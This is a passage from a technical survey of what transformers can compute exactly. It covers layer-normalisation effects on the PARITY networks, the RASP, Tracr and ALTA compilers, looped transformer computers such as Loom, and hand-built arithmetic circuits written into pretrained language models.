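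### Turning tiny differences into definite answers

The MAJORITY network gives $z=1/n$ when there is one more 1 than 0, so its confidence fades as the string gets longer. Post-norm with $\varepsilon=0$ can fix this. An extra layer clears every coordinate except two, leaving $(z,-z,0,\dots,0)$. This vector has variance $2z^2/d$, so normalisation turns it into

$$\left(\pm\sqrt{d/2},\;\mp\sqrt{d/2},\;0,\dots,0\right),$$

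with signs that depend only on the sign of $z$. An arbitrarily small $z$ therefore gives the same output as a large one. Ties need separate treatment, since $z=0$ leaves nothing to divide by. The network can avoid this by subtracting $1/(2n)$ from $z$ first, which makes a tie slightly negative and leaves every other sign unchanged.

Yang and colleagues give a recipe for amplifying many numbers at once. If every coordinate is at least $\delta$ in size, two ReLU units per coordinate clip it to $\delta$ or $-\delta$:

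$$\mathrm{clip}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\delta)-\delta.$$

With mirrored coordinates, the clipped vector has mean 0 and standard deviation $\delta$, so normalisation makes every entry exactly 1 or $-1$. This solves the earlier problem of truth values that shrink as $1/n$. However, every coordinate must be clipped, because a single large one would keep the rest small after normalisation. In a pre-norm transformer, the designer can instead use $W_N$ to select which coordinates to amplify.

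With $\varepsilon>0$, normalisation enlarges a difference by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is about 316 for $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. This helps with short inputs, but a fixed factor cannot compensate for a $z$ that keeps shrinking as inputs get longer.

### The PARITY network in full

The two-layer PARITY network of Chiang and Cholak shows how much depends on $\varepsilon$. An earlier section described its steps, and here are its weights, first without normalisation. A special token occupies position 0, $n$ counts that token too, and $k$ is the number of ones. Each position has nine coordinates:

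| Coordinate | Contents at position $i$ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 if the token is 0, 1 or the special token, respectively | word embedding |
| 4 | $i/n$ | positional encoding |
| 5 | $(-1)^i$ | positional encoding |
| 6 | $k/n$ | attention, layer 1 |
| 7 | $1/n$ | attention, layer 1 |
| 8 | $1/n$ if $i=k$, otherwise 0 | feed-forward, layer 1 |
| 9 | $z$ at the special token, otherwise 0 | attention, layer 2 |

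Let $E_{r,c}$ be the $9\times9$ matrix with a 1 in row $r$ and column $c$ and zeros elsewhere. The first layer uses one head, which averages coordinates 2 and 3 over all positions and writes the results to coordinates 6 and 7. Its weights are

$$W_Q=W_K=0,\qquad W_V=E_{6,2}+E_{7,3}.$$

The feed-forward layer has three hidden units and no biases:

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&-1&0&1&-1&0&0\\0&0&0&-1&0&1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&-1&0&1&1&0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \text{row 8 of }W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&-2&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

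All other rows of $W_2$ are zero. In the second layer, both heads use the query $c\,x_3$, which is $c$ at the special token and 0 elsewhere. One head has the key $-x_5$ and the value matrix $E_{9,8}$, so it gives more weight to odd positions. The other has the key $x_5$ and the value matrix $-E_{9,8}$, so it gives more weight to even positions and subtracts the attended value. The second feed-forward layer is zero, and the output is coordinate 9.

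For the string 10110, $n=6$ and $k=3$. The first layer stores $\tfrac16$ in coordinate 8 at position 3 and zero at every other position. With $c=1$, the head that favours odd positions gives position 3 a weight of 0.294, and the other head gives it 0.040. The output is $(0.294-0.040)/6=0.042$, which is positive, so the network accepts.

When $n$ is odd, there is one more even position than odd. The two softmax denominators then differ:

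$$Z_1=\tfrac{n-1}2e^c+\tfrac{n+1}2e^{-c},\qquad Z_2=\tfrac{n+1}2e^c+\tfrac{n-1}2e^{-c}.$$

The output is

$$z=\frac{(n+1)\sinh 2c}{n\,Z_1Z_2}\;\;(k\text{ odd}),\qquad z=-\frac{(n-1)\sinh 2c}{n\,Z_1Z_2}\;\;(k\text{ even}).$$

The paper prints $\cosh$ in the first formula, but the algebra gives $\sinh$. The sign is right for every string. The empty string gives $z=0$, which the network correctly rejects.

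Chiang and Cholak add post-norm in two stages. They first add a negated copy of every coordinate, which doubles the width to 18. The feed-forward layers have no biases, so when layer normalisation rescales their input, their output is rescaled by the same factor. This factor varies with position because $i/n$ does, but it is nearly equal at neighbouring positions. The two heads stay balanced and $z$ keeps its sign.

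They then add a third layer for amplification. Its attention does nothing, and its feed-forward layer cancels the whole stream and writes $z$ and $-z$ to the first two coordinates. If $\mathbf u$ is the row of output weights that reads $z$ from the old stream, the matrices are

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}I\\-I\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}-I&I\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf u&-\mathbf u\\-\mathbf u&\mathbf u\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

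With $\varepsilon=0$ and 18 coordinates, normalisation turns $z$ into exactly 3 or $-3$ for every string except the empty one. An output weight of 1 then gives the right answer a probability of 95.3 per cent at every length, and a weight of 2 gives 99.75 per cent. Chiang and Cholak use the same layer to prove that if a post-norm transformer with $\varepsilon=0$ recognises a language, another one recognises it with a cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

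They tested the PARITY network, and a similar one for FIRST, on 1,000 random strings at each of many lengths. Without normalisation, the cross-entropy quickly approached 1 bit. With $\varepsilon>0$ it was lower but still rose towards 1 bit as the strings got longer. With $\varepsilon=0$ it didn't depend on length.

Applying just the final normalisation to the $z$ of the original network shows the same pattern. With $c=1$ and an output weight of 1, the cross-entropy in bits is:

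| $n$ | No normalisation | $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.966 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.999999 | 0.9997 | 0.070 |

In real arithmetic, all three networks still classify every string correctly. With $\varepsilon>0$, normalisation is Lipschitz, so Hahn's bound applies and the margin must shrink.

For FIRST, multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$, as in the earlier section, fixes the problem even with a positive $\varepsilon$. The size of $z$ is then above $\tfrac14$ before normalisation, and Chiang and Cholak show that for small $\varepsilon$ the normalised output stays above about 0.55 at every length.

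### Whether theorists should assume $\varepsilon=0$

One argument for $\varepsilon=0$ is that the original definition of layer normalisation had no $\varepsilon$. Merrill and Sabharwal define normalisation without it, and Li and colleagues still do so in 2026. Many of these theorems already let numerical precision grow with the input length, and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink as the input grows would often be enough. For the PARITY network, $\varepsilon$ would have to shrink roughly as $1/n^4$, to about $10^{-13}$ at $n=1{,}000$.

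However, a deployed model has a positive $\varepsilon$ that stays the same at every length. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero also makes normalisation discontinuous. It can then amplify a rounding error in a number that should be zero into a confident answer, and a vector that is exactly zero has no normalised value.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ affects only some results. Mirrored coordinates and codes of constant variance work with any $\varepsilon$. The upper bounds on what transformers can compute also hold for any $\varepsilon$. Chiang and colleagues show that activations stay bounded even with $\varepsilon=0$, and that fixed-precision transformers with normalisation remain within a logic strictly weaker than TC0. The layer-norm hash requires $\varepsilon=0$, as does any fixed margin on long inputs that comes only from normalisation. Svete and colleagues note more generally that transformer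 variants with slightly different assumptions can differ substantially in what they compute.

Chiang and Cholak conclude that low cross-entropy is probably not a useful measure of what an architecture can express, since it can depend on such a small detail. Kövér and colleagues take the other view and require a fixed margin for acceptance. By that definition, a bounded transformer with fixed weights and a positive $\varepsilon$ cannot represent PARITY at every length, although Chiang and Cholak's network classifies every string correctly.

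## Compilers and computers built from transformer weights

Writing weights one coordinate at a time is slow, and mistakes are easy to make even in a two-layer network. A compiler instead translates a short, human-written program into weight matrices by fixed rules, with no training. Other researchers have built a single set of weights that acts as a small computer and can run new programs without being changed. Because these networks run as code, anyone can compare their output with what the program should produce.

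### A programming language shaped like a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input. The two built-in sequences are `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Elementwise operations, such as `indices + 1`, act on each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. Moving information between positions takes two operations that together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and marks which positions each position should attend to. `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions, or returns 0 if none are marked.

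This program reverses its input:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), indicator(indices == 0))
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "abcde", `select(1, 1, ==)` in the first line selects every position. The indicator is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.2 at all five positions (*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, 2024), and the reciprocal gives the length, 5. The second line uses the length to compute the queries 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The third line looks up the characters at those indices and returns "edcba". The program needs two attention layers because the queries in the second depend on the result of the first.

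Weiss and colleagues built a tool that works out how many layers and heads a RASP program needs. For a program that checks whether two types of brackets balance independently, it gives two layers and three heads, the same as an earlier hand-built transformer. But the tool doesn't produce weights, and a ReLU layer can only approximate some of the arithmetic that RASP allows, such as reciprocals.

"Thinking Like Transformers" tests whether real transformers can follow such programs by training some on RASP solutions. One task was to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. A two-layer transformer reached 99.9 per cent accuracy, but it was trained on the program's attention patterns as well as the right answers.

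### Tracr: from a program to named coordinates

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing step with a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. Their main example computes the fraction of tokens up to each position that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first builds a graph of the operations and lists every value each one could produce. The lists are finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length. Tracr then translates each operation separately, making feed-forward blocks from elementwise operations and an attention head from each pair of `select` and `aggregate`. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, and assembles the matrices.

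The compiled network has 14 coordinates, each with a name. Twelve hold the input, including one-hot codes for tokens and positions and a coordinate called `one` that is always 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "xacx", preceded by a start token, the coordinates that matter are:

| Coordinate | x | a | c | x | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | word embedding |
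| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | feed-forward, layer 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | attention, layer 2 |

The attention sublayer of layer 1 and the feed-forward sublayer of layer 2 do nothing. Tracr includes them because every layer must have both parts.

In the working head, the product of the query and key matrices has a 1 for every pair in which the key's position is no later than the query's. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100. RASP lets a position select nothing, but softmax weights must sum to 1, so Tracr gives the start token a score of 50. The start token then receives significant attention only when a position selects nothing else. At the last "x", four letters score 100 each and the start token gets about $5\times10^{-23}$ of the weight, so the result rounds to exactly 1/2 in 32-bit arithmetic.

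The start token also helps with counting. Suppose a position selects $w$ others, and the start token has the same score as they do. If the head's value is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere, the average is

$$x=\frac{1}{1+w},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac1x-1.$$

A feed-forward layer then converts $x$ into $w$. Only finitely many values of $x$ can occur, so the layer can treat each as a separate case and doesn't need a formula for the reciprocal. Tracr uses this to sort a list with no repeated numbers. For 30, 10, 20, the first layer counts how many numbers are smaller than each one and gets 2, 0, 1. These counts are the numbers' sorted positions, starting from 0, and an attention head in the second layer moves each number to its position.

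Tracr omits layer normalisation, so its weights won't work in a standard pretrained model without changes. It also bans RASP selections that combine conditions with "and", "or" or "not". For example, implementing "or" by adding the scores for two conditions would give 2 to positions that meet both and 1 to positions that meet only one. Tracr multiplies scores by 100, so the positions that meet both would take nearly all the attention, although "or" should treat all positions that meet either condition equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of scores fixes this in general if the head reads the four sequences involved from separate coordinates. The programmer can get around the restriction by first merging two variables into one that records both values, but this multiplies their sizes, so two variables with 20 values each become one with 400.

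Width grows quickly even without such merging. A numerical variable takes one coordinate, but a variable with $k$ possible values usually takes $k$, and Tracr reserves those coordinates in every layer. Heads can match only one-hot codes, so reversing up to 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 coordinates for the positions and about as many for the computed queries.

Much of this width is unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues froze a compiled network's layers and trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer coordinates. The fraction program worked as well with 6 coordinates as with 14. The sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the compressed network seemed to store each target position as a single number instead of a one-hot code, so it no longer worked quite as the program specified. This matters because Tracr is mainly meant to give researchers networks with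 a known mechanism, on which they can test tools for explaining trained networks.

Lindner and colleagues tested Tracr by compiling and running programs for every task in the RASP paper, after rewriting a few to avoid features Tracr doesn't allow. They don't prove that every compiled network matches its program, and some numerical operations are only approximate.

### ALTA: loops and sparse rules

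A RASP program has a fixed number of steps, so it can't repeat an operation until the job is done. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit with a new language and compiler. An ALTA program describes one layer, and the compiled transformer applies that layer repeatedly. The program can specify when to stop, so the number of repetitions can depend on the input. A looped transformer of this kind is called a Universal Transformer.

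Their shortest program for PARITY works from left to right. Each position stores a parity bit and a mark called `done`, and the start token begins with parity 0 and `done` set. In every round, two heads copy both values from the position to the left. If the neighbour is done and the current position isn't, the position combines the two parities and marks itself as done. On the string 101, the parity bits change as follows, with an asterisk for "done":

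| Round | Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0* | 1* | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0* | 1* | 1* | 1 |
| 3 | 0* | 1* | 1* | 0* |

The last bit is 0, because the string has an even number of ones.

ALTA turns the feed-forward part of the program into "if–then" rules, each of which takes one hidden unit. For example, one rule changes the parity from 1 to 0 if the position isn't done, its neighbour is done, and both parities are 1. All variables have one-hot codes, so each of these four conditions is a coordinate that holds 0 or 1. If the coordinates are $c_1,\dots,c_4$, the hidden unit computes

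$$h=\sigma(c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4-3),\qquad \sigma(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1).$$

This is 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The output weights are $-1$ for the coordinate "parity is 1" and $+1$ for the coordinate "parity is 0", so the residual connection replaces the old value with the new one. A second rule changes the parity from 0 to 1, and a third sets the `done` mark. The remaining four rules clear the copied values so the next round can write new ones.

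A transformer with seven hidden units and two heads can therefore decide PARITY for strings of any length. Chiang and Cholak's network needs only two layers, but it requires more numerical precision as the string gets longer. The ALTA network stores only bits, but it needs one round per token.

Rules also make complicated programs practical. Suppose a layer has to check whether six letters form one of 1,000 known words. A table of every combination needs $26^6$ entries, or about 309 million, while ALTA needs 1,000 rules.

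The addition program adds two whole numbers from right to left. In each round, it reads one digit from each number, adds them and the carry, and writes one digit of the answer. The layer has six heads and 884 hidden units, and numbers with up to $N$ digits take $N+2$ rounds. Shaw and colleagues tested the compiled network on samples of numbers with 1 to 50 digits and found no errors.

Their largest program solves SCAN, a set of tasks that require translating commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. It parses the command into a tree, using extra tokens as memory, and then walks through the tree to write the actions. The program's variables can take more than $10^{60}$ combinations of values, but it compiles to fewer than 2,000 hidden units and 13 heads. The longest examples take up to 512 rounds. The compiled network answers every SCAN example correctly.

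These compiled networks also omit layer normalisation. Their attention is softmax with large scores, so they match the program only up to numerical error.

### Why training misses the compiled algorithm

Since the compiled weights exist, Shaw and colleagues could ask why training doesn't find them. They trained ordinary transformers on PARITY with strings of up to 20 bits. The models got every string of these lengths right but did little better than guessing on strings with more than 20 ones.

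One possible reason is that the training data don't determine the algorithm. Shaw and colleagues call a set of rules minimal for a training set if deleting any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an output on that set. For example, a program that counts the ones and looks up whether the count is odd has a separate rule for each count. If no training string has 25 ones, the rule for 25 never applies, so the data don't constrain the weights that encode it.

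A theorem about the feed-forward weights uses a loss that adds the error in reproducing the program's steps to a small penalty on the size of the weights. If the rules are minimal, slightly changing any single compiled weight increases the loss. If they aren't, at least one weight can shrink without affecting the error. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the compiled weights, and changing several weights at once might still reduce the loss.

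To test the idea, they trained feed-forward layers to reproduce every intermediate step of three parity programs and compiled all the other weights. Ordinary training, by contrast, used only the final answers:

| What the model learned from | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the left-to-right program, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps of the left-to-right program, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
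| Steps of the counting program | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Final answers only, best of eight models | 100% | 65% | 52% |

The first three rows agree with the theory. With absolute positions, the training data contain nothing past position 20. The counting program can handle longer strings if the number of ones appeared in training. The left-to-right program with relative positions uses all its rules even on short strings, so it generalizes to any length.

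Missing data therefore can't fully explain why ordinary training fails. Models can learn the left-to-right program from the short strings when they see every step, but not when they see only the answers. Their errors then resemble those of the counting program, even though it needs 31 rules for strings of up to 20 bits and the left-to-right program needs seven. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training favours algorithms that need few layers over those with few rules.

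The SCAN results support the same conclusion. Even without the rules that the training examples never used, the program solved the hardest test sets perfectly, but no transformer trained on commands and actions scored above 13 per cent on them. Adding layers, up to 256 each in the encoder and decoder, didn't help. Two-layer models could already fit the training data, so fitting it didn't require the long, step-by-step solution.

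### A one-instruction computer in a loop

Tracr and ALTA produce new weights for every program. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) instead gives weights that run any program placed in the input. The computer has one instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses $a$, $b$ and $c$. It subtracts the number at $a$ from the number at $b$ and stores the result at $b$. If the result is zero or negative, the computer jumps to instruction $c$, and otherwise it continues with the next instruction. With 5 at $a$ and 2 at $b$, for example, it stores $-3$ at $b$ and jumps to $c$. This instruction is enough to write any program, if memory is unlimited.

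The input is a row of vectors. Some hold data, some hold instructions, and the first ones serve as a scratchpad. The scratchpad also stores the program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. Addresses and numbers are lists of bits, with $-1$ for 0 and $+1$ for 1. One pass through the transformer executes one instruction, and the output becomes the next input.

To fetch an instruction, a head compares the program counter with the address of every position. Queries and keys use the same matrix, so the scratchpad matches itself as well as the instruction it wants. If $\mathbf v_1$ is the scratchpad's old content and $\mathbf v_i$ is the instruction, the head returns their average, and the feed-forward layer recovers the instruction:

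$$2\cdot\frac{\mathbf v_1+\mathbf v_i}{2}-\mathbf v_1=\mathbf v_i.$$

Two heads then read the numbers at $a$ and $b$ in the same way. The next three layers subtract the first number from the second by flipping the bits of the first, adding 1 and adding the second. Another head writes the result to address $b$, using the same averaging in the opposite direction.

For the jump, the network needs a flag that is 1 if the result is zero or negative. Let the result have bits $r_1,\dots,r_N$, where $r_N=+1$ marks a negative number. The flag and the next program counter are

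$$\text{flag}=\mathrm{ReLU}(r_N)+\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-N-\sum_{k}r_k\Big),$$

$$\mathbf p_{\text{next}}=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf p_{+1}-\text{flag})+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf p_c-1+\text{flag})-1.$$

The second term of the flag is 1 only if every bit is $-1$, which is the code for zero. (The paper prints $1+N$ instead of $1-N$, which would make the flag positive for every number.) The formula returns $\mathbf p_{+1}$, the address of the next instruction, when the flag is 0, and $\mathbf p_c$, the jump address, when the flag is 1.

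The last layer uses a staircase function to restore every entry to exactly $-1$, 0 or 1, so in real arithmetic the softmax errors don't build up, however long the program runs. The network has ten layers and two heads. Its width grows with the logarithm of the input length, so a larger memory needs a new set of weights.

Giannou and colleagues also replace subtraction with a set of built-in functions. A 13-layer transformer can then invert matrices or train a small neural network by gradient descent, following a procedure written entirely in its input. But these functions are inexact because they use softmax to approximate smooth functions and products.

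Giannou and colleagues support their constructions with a proof, but they didn't test how efficient the constructions are or fully analyse their behaviour in finite precision. The design requires a loop, full attention in both directions and the absence of layer normalisation. It also keeps instructions separate from data, so a program can't modify itself. A SUBLEQ interpreter that Shaw and colleagues wrote in ALTA doesn't have this restriction. It takes only three layers per instruction, but the number of hidden units grows as the cube of the number of values a memory cell can hold, reaching on the order of 17 million for 8-bit numbers.

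### Loom: 22 instructions in eight layers

Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, a paper from April, turned this design into a computer that runs compiled C programs. It has fewer layers than the original but far more instructions:

| Stage | Giannou and colleagues | Loom |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the instruction | 1 layer | 1 layer |
| Read the data | 1 | 2 |
| Subtract | 3 | 1 |
| Write the result | 1 | 1 |
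| Choose the next instruction | 3 | 2 |
| Correct errors | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |
| Instructions available | 1 | 22 |

Loom turns every instruction into a subtraction, so the extra instructions need no arithmetic layers of their own. To add 1, it subtracts $-1$. To copy a number, it subtracts 0 from it and stores the result at the new address. The second layer decodes the instruction and prepares the two numbers, and the fourth layer subtracts them.

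The subtraction takes one layer instead of three because each bit of the answer depends on a single difference. For the bit with place value $P$, let $D$ be the difference between the two numbers after dropping all higher bits. The answer has a 1 in that place exactly when $-P\le D\le-1$ or $D\ge P$. In the code that uses $-1$ and $+1$, the bit is

$$r=2\big(\mathbf 1[D\ge-P]+\mathbf 1[D\le-1]+\mathbf 1[D\ge P]\big)-3,$$

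where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Since $D$ is a whole number, two ReLU units compute each bracket, which makes six units per bit.

For 5 minus 3, or 101 minus 011 in binary, the last bits give $D=1-1=0$, so the ones bit is 0. The last two bits give $D=1-3=-2$, so the twos bit is 1. All three bits give $D=2$, which is less than 4, so the fours bit is 0. The answer is 010, which is 2.

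Turkcan describes three sizes, all with the same eight-layer design:

| Width | Positions | Memory cells | Instruction slots | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 512 | 160 | 320 | 7.4 MB |
| 155 | 1,024 | 64 | 928 | about 16 MB |
| 164 | 2,048 | 224 | 1,792 | about 29 MB |

The middle version has 4.7 million parameters, but 99.9 per cent of them are zero and the rest take only 27 different values. Its memory cells hold 8-bit numbers, from $-128$ to 127.

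The compiler accepts a subset of C with whole numbers, arrays, loops, conditions and simple functions. Turkcan used it to compile a sorting program, a Snake game, a simple 3D shooting game and a Sudoku solver. Adding an instruction that writes to a computed address shortens the Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284, which fits in the smallest version. Without that instruction, the compiler has to test each possible address in turn.

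Loom is supported by more kinds of evidence than the earlier systems. Turkcan proved that its subtraction is correct and also checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The complete system passed 111 tests: 42 of single instructions, 19 of interactions among several heads, and 50 of compiled C programs. An ordinary interpreter that runs the same instructions without a transformer gave identical results. The tests don't cover every program, and some instructions have preconditions that the compiler doesn't check. For instance, the instruction that searches memory for a value returns a meaningless mixture of addresses if the value occurs twice.

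Loom is also slow. One instruction takes about 10 milliseconds on a gaming graphics card. A move in Snake needs about 84 instructions, or 0.8 seconds, and one update of the 3D game takes about five seconds. Turkcan also put the network on a programmable chip, where it could add 1 to a number but took 0.3 seconds per instruction.

Like the original design, Loom needs a loop and has neither a causal mask nor layer normalisation. It multiplies its attention scores by 10, which widens the score gap between its binary position codes from 2 to 20. When the middle version fetches an instruction, all the wrong positions together get at most about a millionth of the attention. The last layer corrects any stored bit that is off by less than 0.1, which leaves a wide margin for error.

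### Percepta's program-executing transformer

A looped computer overwrites its memory after every step, whereas a language model can only add tokens. An entry dated 11 March 2026 in Percepta's *Field Notes* describes a computer that works within this limit and runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. The full post, *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), explains that the system turns C code into tokens, which the model executes without calling an outside tool, writing out the execution one token at a time.

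According to Turkcan, the network is an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that C compilers can produce. It has seven layers, a width of 36 and 18 attention heads with two coordinates each. Like the Turing-machine constructions described earlier, it retrieves the current contents of memory from the record of earlier steps in the run.

The record keeps growing, and ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the millionth token needs a million comparisons per head. Percepta avoids this by giving every head only two coordinates. Each key is then a point in a plane, and the key with the highest score is the point farthest in the direction of the query. That point is always a corner of the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. If the system keeps the corners in order, it can find the right one by repeatedly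 halving the list, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million corners.

In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, the blogger @austegard.com, who set out to validate Percepta's claims, reports that the keys for memory addresses lie on a parabola, as in the quadratic lookup, so every address is a corner of the hull. A plain version of that lookup would also have the rounding problem described earlier.

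With this method, the model produces more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card.

The main difference from a standard transformer is the attention. Language models usually have heads with dozens of coordinates or more, and there is no comparably simple way to keep a convex hull in order in that many dimensions. The shortcut also finds only the highest-scoring key, so it computes hard attention instead of softmax.

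## Exact circuits placed inside pretrained language models

In Tracr, Loom and similar systems, the designers could leave out normalisation, add biases and use as many coordinates as they needed. In a pretrained language model, these choices are already fixed. It typically has RMSNorm, gated feed-forward layers without biases, rotary position encodings and 16-bit numbers, and its residual stream is already full of information that the model needs.

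Three studies from November 2026 put circuits into pretrained language models. Sah wrote arithmetic circuits into two mid-sized models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, gave an AI agent tools to write new abilities into two smaller models. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, compiled a small trained story-writing network into a larger conversational model.

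| Study | Layers added | Width of the residual stream | Main tests of exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah | none | from 2,560 to 3,700 (Granite) or 5,115 (Qwen) | 1,200 arithmetic problems; all 576 logical formulas of one type |
| Rivadeneira Quintero | none | unchanged | addition up to 30 digits; multiplication up to 20 digits |
| Chawla and Dhiman | 40, placed before the original 24 | from 1,024 to 5,632 | runs of 300 characters, compared with a whole-number version of the story model |

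### The unknown scale

Suppose a circuit stores a number $x$ in one coordinate of the stream. RMSNorm rescales the whole vector $\mathbf h$, so the next sublayer receives $\lambda x$, where

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac1D\|\mathbf h\|^2+\varepsilon}}$$

and $D$ is the width. The designer can't know $\lambda$ in advance, because it depends on everything else in the stream. It can vary by a factor of more than 250. But normalisation preserves the ratio of two coordinates, so Sah stores a reference number $r$, usually 1, beside $x$. The next sublayer then receives $\lambda x$ and $\lambda r$.

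Arithmetic circuits constantly need thresholds, such as an output of 1 when a column of digits adds up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. A single gated layer without biases can't compute a threshold if $\lambda$ may be arbitrarily small. Each hidden unit computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are weighted sums of the inputs. Scaling the inputs by $\lambda$ turns $a$ and $b$ into $\lambda a$ and $\lambda b$. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(s)$ is $s$ times a number between 0 and 1,

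$$|\mathrm{SiLU}(\lambda a)\,\lambda b|\le\lambda^2|ab|.$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the output of every unit goes to zero, and so does the output of the layer, but a threshold's output should stay at 1. The same proof covers GELU.

If $\lambda$ has a known minimum, this argument no longer rules out a single layer, but it does show that the layer needs large weights. The product of the norms of the three weight matrices must grow as the inverse square of the minimum, so a minimum 250 times smaller requires a product 62,500 times larger.

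### Recovering a ratio with a logarithmic grid

Sah's remedy starts from an integral in which $\lambda$ cancels:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\mathrm{SiLU}(-e^{u}\lambda r)\,(-e^{u}\lambda x)\,du=\frac xr\int_0^\infty\frac{t}{e^t+1}\,dt=\frac{\pi^2}{12}\cdot\frac xr.$$

The substitution $t=e^u\lambda r$ gives the second expression. The quantity inside the first integral has the form of a hidden unit in a gated layer, so a layer can approximate the integral by a sum over evenly spaced values of $u$:

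$$\frac xr\approx\frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2}\sum_k\mathrm{SiLU}(-e^{k\Delta}\lambda r)\,(-e^{k\Delta}\lambda x).$$

In unit $k$, the gate branch has weight $-e^{k\Delta}$ on the reference, and the other branch has the same weight on $x$. With a spacing of $\Delta=0.55$ and unlimited units, the error is below seven parts in a million.

Only a few units contribute much at any one scale. For $x=r=\lambda=1$, units $-1$ to 3 contribute 0.08, 0.18, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10, and the rest contribute about 0.05 together. If $\lambda$ falls by a factor of 245, which is $e^{10\times0.55}$, the same contributions come from the units ten places further along. The sum is still 1, although the product in unit 0 falls from 0.27 to 0.000008.

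A threshold takes two of these layers. To test whether a whole number $x$ is at least 10, the first layer computes

$$p=\mathrm{SiLU}(s)\,s,\qquad s=\beta\lambda(x-9.5r),$$

with $\beta$ large enough that $s$ is at least 16 in size even at the smallest expected $\lambda$. Then $p$ is at least about 256 when $x=10$, but at most 0.00003 when $x=9$. RMSNorm multiplies $p$ by another unknown factor before the next layer, which uses the grid to compute the ratio of $p$ to itself. That ratio is 1 if $p$ lies within the range of the grid. If $p$ is far below the range, every unit's output is tiny and the sum is close to 0.

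The two-layer threshold still needs a smallest $\lambda$, because a finite grid covers only a finite range. Its advantage is that a few dozen units can cover the variation that real models produce.

### Moving numbers between tokens

Rotary encodings affect how a head fetches a number from a chosen distance. If $\delta$ is the number of places between a token and the target, the score is proportional to

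$$S(\delta)=\sum_m w_m\cos(\delta\omega_m),$$

where the model fixes the frequencies $\omega_m$ and the designer chooses the weights $w_m$. Granite's frequencies are suited to long texts, and many of them change very slowly from one token to the next. With only positive weights, wrong positions score 0.61 or more against the target's 1. Sah makes some weights negative, which keeps the score at $-0.355$ or less at every wrong position up to 1,024 tokens away.

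Tokens that hold nothing for the circuit have a zero key and a zero value, so they score 0. If the target is one of them, the other tokens score below zero and the head's output is close to zero. If the target holds a number, the head returns the number and its reference. The source token's unknown scale multiplies both, and a logarithmic grid recovers their ratio.

The circuit needs a different mechanism in Qwen because 24 of Qwen's 32 layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which update a running memory instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. The circuit switches this memory off in its own heads and uses a short convolution in the same layers. This convolution can copy a number from up to three tokens back, and several such layers in a row can reach nine tokens back.

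### Why the circuit needs its own coordinates

A circuit also needs somewhere to store its intermediate results. One option is to clear $K$ directions of the existing residual stream. Let $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_d$ be the eigenvalues of the average of $\mathbf h\mathbf h^\top$ over ordinary text, which measure how much the model uses each direction. However the designer chooses the $K$ directions, the average squared error is at least

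$$\sigma_{d-K+1}+\dots+\sigma_d,$$

the sum of the $K$ smallest eigenvalues. In the trained models that Sah studied, none of the eigenvalues is zero, so clearing any direction loses information.

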